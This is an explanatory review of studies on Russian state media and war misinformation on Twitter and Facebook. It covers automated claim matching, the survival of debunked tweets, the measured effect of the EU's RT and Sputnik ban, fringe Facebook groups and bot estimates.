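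The researchers needed people to label those examples by hand, but 2 million tweets were too many to read. They used a related model, RoBERTa, to convert every claim and tweet into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each claim, they kept the 100 tweets with the most similar vectors. Some tweets came up for several claims, which left 5,872 different tweets to label. Of these, 2,359 discussed at least one claim.

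La Gatta and colleagues scored the first step with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged tweets that discuss a claim, and recall (*R*) is the share of claim-discussing tweets that the model flags. The formula is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a model scores well only if both are high. The model scored 80.6%, an average of 76% for tweets that discuss a claim and 85% for tweets that do not. The score fell to 77.6% on claims that were not in the training data, which is the more realistic test because new rumours appear every day in a war.

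The second step worked better. It ranked the right claim first for 86% of tweets and in the top three for 96%. For claims that were new to the model, the figures were 82% and 96%.

The first step did much worse on the whole collection than in tests. La Gatta and colleagues read 100 of the tweets the system had flagged there, and only 36 discussed one of the false claims. The other 64 were general comments or news about the war. For 34 of the 36, the second model ranked the right claim in its top three.

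Much of the drop in precision arises because tweets discussing a claim made up a larger share of the labelled set than of the full collection. Their share of the labelled set was 40%, because the researchers had picked tweets that resembled a claim. If the share across the collection was 9%, then 90 of every 1,000 tweets would discuss a claim, and the model, with its measured recall of 73%, would catch about 66 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 13% of the other 910, or 117 tweets. Of the 183 flagged tweets, 66 would be correct, which is 36%, the same share the researchers found.

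The model also missed more relevant tweets than its test scores implied. By the same calculation, about three in every 100 tweets it did not flag would be relevant, but the researchers read 100 of these and found 12. The paper does not give the share of tweets that the model flagged. If both samples are representative, the model missed more relevant tweets than it found unless it flagged more than a quarter of the collection. Fact-checkers could still use such a system to suggest tweets for a person to read, but it was not accurate enough to measure how far false claims had spread, let alone to delete tweets automatically.

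A tweet can also match a claim that its author does not believe. One of the 83 claims was that Russian forces were not striking Ukrainian cities. A tweet that described Russian strikes on several cities as mass murder matches this claim because it discusses the same events. La Gatta and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that a false claim can become true, and give the example of NATO members supplying Ukraine with weapons.

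Language models have improved greatly since then, and researchers now do this kind of matching across many languages. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a contest in which 31 teams built systems to find the right fact-check for a social media post, sometimes in a different language from the post. *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) reports 92% accuracy within one language and 85% across languages when searching a large multilingual collection instead of 83 English claims. Extra training is no longer essential, since *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) reports good results from off-the-shelf models after translating everything into English. In its tests, larger models consistently did better.

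This progress is mostly in the second step, which already worked fairly well in 2023. The contest did not test the harder task of finding the few relevant tweets among millions. Researchers can now ask a general-purpose language model whether a tweet supports or rejects a claim, which would address the problem of refutations. With any model, the method can find only claims that someone has already checked.

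### What happened to tweets that fact-checkers had debunked

In *Too Little, Too Late*, Gautam Kishore Shahi and Yelena Mejova collected 7,702 articles about the war from 52 fact-checking sites and extracted the tweets that the articles had judged false or partly false. They did not use automatic matching, and they checked by hand that each tweet made the claim instead of debunking it. After removing duplicates, they had 575 tweets, and 500 of these also appeared in a separate collection of streamed tweets, which let them trace the retweets.

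In May 2024, more than a year after the last of these tweets was posted, 84% were still online. Shahi and Mejova's breakdown shows that Twitter acted against at most about 7% of the tweets, although they write that its measures affected about a sixth. Of the 80 or so tweets that were not fully available, 43 had been deleted, which usually means that the author took them down. Another 33 came from suspended accounts, and Twitter had marked only one as breaking its rules.

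Shahi and Mejova note that their result is similar to the 8–15% that Pierri and colleagues found. Both figures need a baseline for comparison, which Shahi and Mejova's study lacks. Pohl and colleagues' data provides a rough one, since 24% of their English tweets about the war had disappeared by January 2023, sixteen months before Shahi and Mejova checked theirs. Tweets that professionals had publicly identified as false may therefore have lasted longer than ordinary ones.

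The choice of tweets probably explains much of this. Fact-checkers concentrate on popular posts, and 39% of the accounts in the study had verified badges, so those accounts are unlikely to be the throwaway spammers that Twitter suspended within days. Fact-checkers may also have missed tweets that disappeared before they could write about them, which would make the survival rate look higher than it was. The 84% figure covers only prominent, mostly English-language misinformation.

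The false claims came from both sides. Shahi and Mejova classed 206 of the 500 tweets as anti-Ukraine or pro-Russia and 184 as pro-Ukraine or anti-Russia. Russia's foreign ministry, the *Kyiv Independent* and the UK Ministry of Defence each had several debunked tweets. Using a list of Russian state websites to find false claims would miss nearly all of those that favoured Ukraine. These also spread further, with the typical anti-Russia tweet getting 628 retweets and the typical anti-Ukraine tweet around 200.

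Anti-Russia tweets were also the most likely to stay online, at 90%, compared with 79% of anti-Ukraine tweets. Users deleted both kinds at about the same rate, so suspensions account for almost all of the gap. They affected 10% of anti-Ukraine tweets and 1% of anti-Russia ones. Shahi and Mejova suggest that a Western company may have been less inclined to act on falsehoods about Russia. Another possible explanation, which the study does not test, is that the accounts posting anti-Ukraine claims broke other rules more often.

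Slow fact-checking was a bigger obstacle than bias. The typical tweet in the study received 90% of its retweets within 28 hours, while the typical fact-check appeared six days after the tweet. Even if Twitter had deleted each tweet as soon as a fact-checker debunked it, most would already have reached nearly everyone they were going to reach.

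## Whether the bans caused the fall in Russian state media

Pierri and colleagues attribute the fall in Russian state media to the platforms' own restrictions, the EU's sanctions and Russia's decision to block Facebook and Twitter, but they did not test any of these explanations. Later research gives good evidence that the EU ban reduced pro-Russian posting on Twitter among people in the EU, at least for two weeks. It is much less clear how much of the worldwide fall the ban caused.

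### Why the timing does not settle it

Because the measures came within days of each other, a chart of daily shares cannot separate their effects. Pierri and colleagues also split their data at the invasion, four days before the first restriction, so their "after" figures include days when RT was still freely available. The war itself may also have discouraged some people from sharing RT.

Where a drop occurred is better evidence of its cause than when it occurred. Russia's block mainly affected users in Russia, while the EU ban and Meta's first restrictions applied inside the EU. Twitter did not limit its labels to one region. Pierri and colleagues pooled posts from every country, so these causes cannot be separated in their data. To isolate the effect of the EU ban, researchers need to compare people who followed the war on the same platform, only some of whom lost access to RT and Sputnik.

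### Comparing the EU with Britain and Switzerland

Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, made that comparison. From 2 March Twitter hid the two outlets' accounts from users in the EU, but users in Switzerland and the UK could still see them. The UK introduced its own ban on 18 March, so the researchers used data only up to 15 March. They analysed 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 users in Switzerland, the UK and five EU countries (Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy).

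Caesmann and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each tweet as pro-Russia, neutral or anti-Russia. They therefore measured what people wrote, whereas Pierri and colleagues counted links.

The main analysis is a triple difference. It focuses on "connected" users, meaning people who had interacted with RT or Sputnik before the ban, or with someone who had. Across all seven countries, 6.2% of users were connected. The researchers measured how much connected EU users' pro-Russian posting changed after the ban, then subtracted the change among unconnected EU users to account for anything that affected everyone in the EU, such as the arrival of refugees. Finally, they made the same comparison in Britain and Switzerland and subtracted that difference too, in case RT's followers everywhere were changing their behaviour.

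The model works with ratios. If *r* is a group's posting after the ban divided by its posting before, the effect is:

(*r* connected, EU ÷ *r* unconnected, EU) ÷ (*r* connected, non-EU ÷ *r* unconnected, non-EU) − 1

If connected EU users posted 30% less after the ban and unconnected ones 10% less, while nothing changed in Britain or Switzerland, the effect would be a fall of about 22% (0.70 ÷ 0.90 − 1).

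Pro-Russian tweets by connected EU users fell by an estimated 21.7%. These users had each posted about one such tweet every two days, so each posted roughly one fewer every nine days. Twitter's labels and Russia's block should have little influence on this estimate, because they did not single out RT's followers in the EU. But the estimate includes the effect of losing RT on television, the web and other platforms, since the EU ban covered all of them.

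The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 21.7% figure includes an adjustment for how pro-Russian each user had been before the ban, and without any adjustments the fall is 13.8%. When the researchers left out France, which had the most connected users, the estimate shrank to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant. The method also assumes that the groups would have continued on parallel trends without the ban, and the evidence for that covers only the six days between the invasion and the ban.

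In a simpler comparison of all EU users with all British and Swiss ones, pro-Russian posting fell by 13.6% in the EU. Total tweets about the war fell by 6.7%, so people were changing what they posted as well as posting less. The 13.6% estimate is easier to challenge, because the EU might have turned against Russia for other reasons in early March. But the fall was about 22% among users close to the outlets and only about 8% among those further away, which a general change of mood would not easily explain. Anti-Russian posting did not change systematically, and neither did the tone of newspaper coverage in the EU compared with the non-EU countries.

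### Direct citations and other posts

Pro-Russian tweets that mentioned or linked to RT or Sputnik fell by about 68% in the EU compared with Britain and Switzerland, but that estimate is based on only 356 users. Tweets that did not cite the outlets fell by 13.1%, and because they were far more common, they account for almost all of the overall decline. Pierri and colleagues counted links, a method that would miss most of this effect.

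The 68% figure is very close to the roughly 69% fall that Pierri and colleagues found in the share of tweets linking to Russian state media. This is probably a coincidence, because the first figure compares users in the EU with users elsewhere, while the second is a fall in the share of tweets worldwide. An EU ban could account for a worldwide fall of that size only if most of the people sharing these links lived in the EU.

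Attention to the outlets seems to have grown outside the EU. After 2 March, mentions of RT and Sputnik rose by about a third in Britain and Switzerland, while they fell by more than half in the EU. A mention can be hostile, however. The rise fits the earlier estimate that the number of links on Twitter probably grew even as their share fell. It also suggests that Twitter's labels did not stop people from talking about RT.

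Russian outlets were also doing well in Latin America. *Working the Western Hemisphere*, which the Washington think tank Brookings published in December 2022, examined Russian state media and diplomatic accounts aimed at the region. Engagement with their posts about Ukraine rose by more than 400% soon after the invasion. Some increase was inevitable once Ukraine became the main news story, but these accounts clearly had not lost their audience. Pierri and colleagues searched with English, Russian and Ukrainian keywords, so they probably missed many of the Spanish posts.

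The growth in mentions outside the EU may also have distorted Caesmann and colleagues' results. If RT redirected its efforts to Britain after the EU banned it, its British followers may have posted more, making the fall in the EU look larger than it was. But the share of pro-Russian tweets in Britain and Switzerland hardly changed, so any such distortion was probably small.

### Whether others filled the gap

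A ban achieves little if other accounts take over. Caesmann and colleagues looked at people who had posted pro-Russian tweets on at least four of the eight days before the ban. In the EU, these users posted 14.5% fewer of these tweets afterwards, and their posts did not attract significantly more engagement. The Russian state news agency TASS, which the EU had not banned, did not significantly increase its output either.

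Caesmann and colleagues think that RT and Sputnik had been setting the agenda for other pro-Russian users. The share of EU users' tweets that covered one of the outlets' five main topics of the day fell from about 8% before the ban to under 7% afterwards. Part of that fall is automatic, since people who post fewer pro-Russian tweets will usually cover fewer of RT's topics. Among pro-Russian tweets alone, the fall was smaller and less certain.

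Fear may also explain the decline. Among frequent posters, the decline came from those whose tweets had been getting the most engagement. They may have relied on RT for material, but they were also the most visible pro-Russian accounts left and may have worried about being targeted next. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters more for deciding whether the ban was acceptable than for judging whether it worked, because frightening people out of lawful speech is a serious harm.

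### The earlier version found a brief effect

The first version of the paper, *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024), reached a much less favourable conclusion. It found that the effect disappeared within two weeks and that the most active pro-Russian accounts may have posted more to compensate. The two versions cover the same seven countries but differ in several ways.

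| | June 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 775,616, English only | 677,780, no stated language limit |
| Share of users in the EU | 39% | about 60% |
| Scoring method | similarity to Russian and Ukrainian government tweets | label from GPT-4o-mini |
| Users closest to the outlets | direct contact only | direct contact or one step away |
| Main outcome | average slant | number of pro-Russian tweets |
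| Effect on those users | down 63.1% | down 21.7% |
| Duration | gone within two weeks | negative on most days for two weeks |

The larger percentage in 2024 describes a change in an average score close to zero. A small change in such a score can produce a large percentage, so the larger figure does not mean the ban looked stronger then.

Caesmann and colleagues had already changed their conclusion in a September 2025 revision, which used the new set of tweets and reported a 10.9% fall per active user day and no substitution. The 2026 version reports almost the same fall, 11.0%, for days on which users tweeted. Its main addition is the triple difference.

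Checks in the 2026 version rule out some explanations for the reversal. Scoring tweets by their similarity to government accounts gave broadly the same result as scoring them with the language model. Counting only users in direct contact with the outlets also made almost no difference. The change of language is a more likely reason, because RT had French and German services and a sample of English tweets leaves out much of what their followers wrote. The change from measuring average slant to counting pro-Russian tweets may also have mattered.

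The newer result is more convincing because its sample represents EU users better. But neither version shows whether the effect lasted into April, and the researchers could not extend the data after Twitter ended free access for academics in February 2023. They also examined only tweets about the war, so they would not have seen people move to Telegram.

### Fringe groups on Facebook

*Blocking the information war?* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) covers a more committed audience over a longer period. It examines 492 public Facebook groups in nine EU countries that regularly shared links to fringe media. Most of the groups were far-right, opposed to vaccines or interested in conspiracy theories. The study compares what the groups shared in the three months before and the three months after 2 March 2022.

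Links to RT and Sputnik fell sharply and stayed low, although some continued to appear. Links to other pro-Russian sites, from a list of 185 addresses, did not increase overall. The paper is inconsistent about links to alternative platforms such as Telegram, Odysee and Rumble. According to the abstract, these rose after the ban, but the detailed results, which are more reliable, show that they stayed high throughout and did not increase.

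The choice of Telegram channels did change. Among the 50 channels the groups shared most, the number spreading pro-Russian claims about Ukraine rose from 7 to 14. This may not be a reaction to the ban, because channels of every kind were posting more about Ukraine by then. The researchers also classified all channels, even those on the "before" list, by their posts between 2 and 20 March, so a channel that took up the subject only after the invasion would count as pro-Russian in both periods.

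All nine countries were in the EU, so the study has no comparison group. Meta had announced its own restrictions two days before the EU ban took effect, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Russia's block on Facebook is an unlikely cause, since the researchers checked that the groups belonged to the countries they claimed to represent. A general loss of interest in fringe material is also unlikely, because links to the other sites and platforms did not show a similar fall. Meta and the EU together probably caused most of the fall in these groups, and some members probably found similar claims on Telegram.

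### Bots and posts without links

Bans on outlets do not directly affect posts by automated accounts that praise Russia without linking to anything. Pierri and colleagues left such posts out, but Geissler and colleagues examined them in *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2023). They searched Twitter for four English hashtags and collected 349,455 pro-Russian messages, about 251,000 of which were retweets. They estimate that the messages reached 14.4 million users.

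They classified 20.28% of the accounts spreading these messages as bots, compared with 14.25% on the pro-Ukrainian side, so bots were a minority in both groups. *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022), which studied similar hashtags, also found bots on both sides. It suggests the Russian and Ukrainian authorities were probably behind them, but bursts of automated activity cannot prove who ran the accounts.

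In *Characterizing the 2022 Russo-Ukrainian Conflict Through the Lenses of Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2022), Caprolu and colleagues examined more than 5 million tweets and found no evidence of massive disinformation campaigns. However, their search excluded retweets, replies, quote tweets and anything with a link, picture or video. Retweets made up about 72% of the messages that Geissler and colleagues collected, so the same search would have missed most of those messages.

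Geissler and colleagues' design has the opposite weakness. They searched for hashtags that expressed support for Russia, so they were bound to find it, and their total does not show how prominent that support was in the wider conversation. Some people also use a hashtag to mock it. The two studies are compatible because a modest pro-Russian campaign that relied on retweets would be obvious in Geissler and colleagues' dataset but almost invisible in the other.

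The definition of a bot matters just as much. Caesmann and colleagues flagged only 1.8% of their users as bots, mostly by looking for accounts that tweeted a lot and had few followers relative to the number of people they followed. Some of the gap between this and Geissler and colleagues' 20% must come from the difference between ordinary European users and people posting pro-Russian hashtags, but some probably comes from the stricter rule. Removing the flagged accounts barely changed the estimated effect of the ban, so the fall in the EU is unlikely to have been simply a bot network shutting down.

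### Reach since 2022

Researchers have since lost both data sources that Pierri and colleagues used, which makes it hard to compare the outlets' reach on X and Meta's platforms in 2026 with their reach in 2022. The EU banned four more Russia-associated outlets in May 2024, and Meta banned RT from its apps worldwide that September. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), from Ferrara's group, looked for accounts acting together on Telegram, X and Facebook before the 2024 US election. It identified 33 closely coordinated Telegram channels, and RT and its video service Ruptly were among the five sites they linked to most. Most connections between platforms were between Telegram and X, while the coordinated Facebook accounts were largely separate. RT's material may therefore still have reached X, but the study did not measure how many people saw it there.
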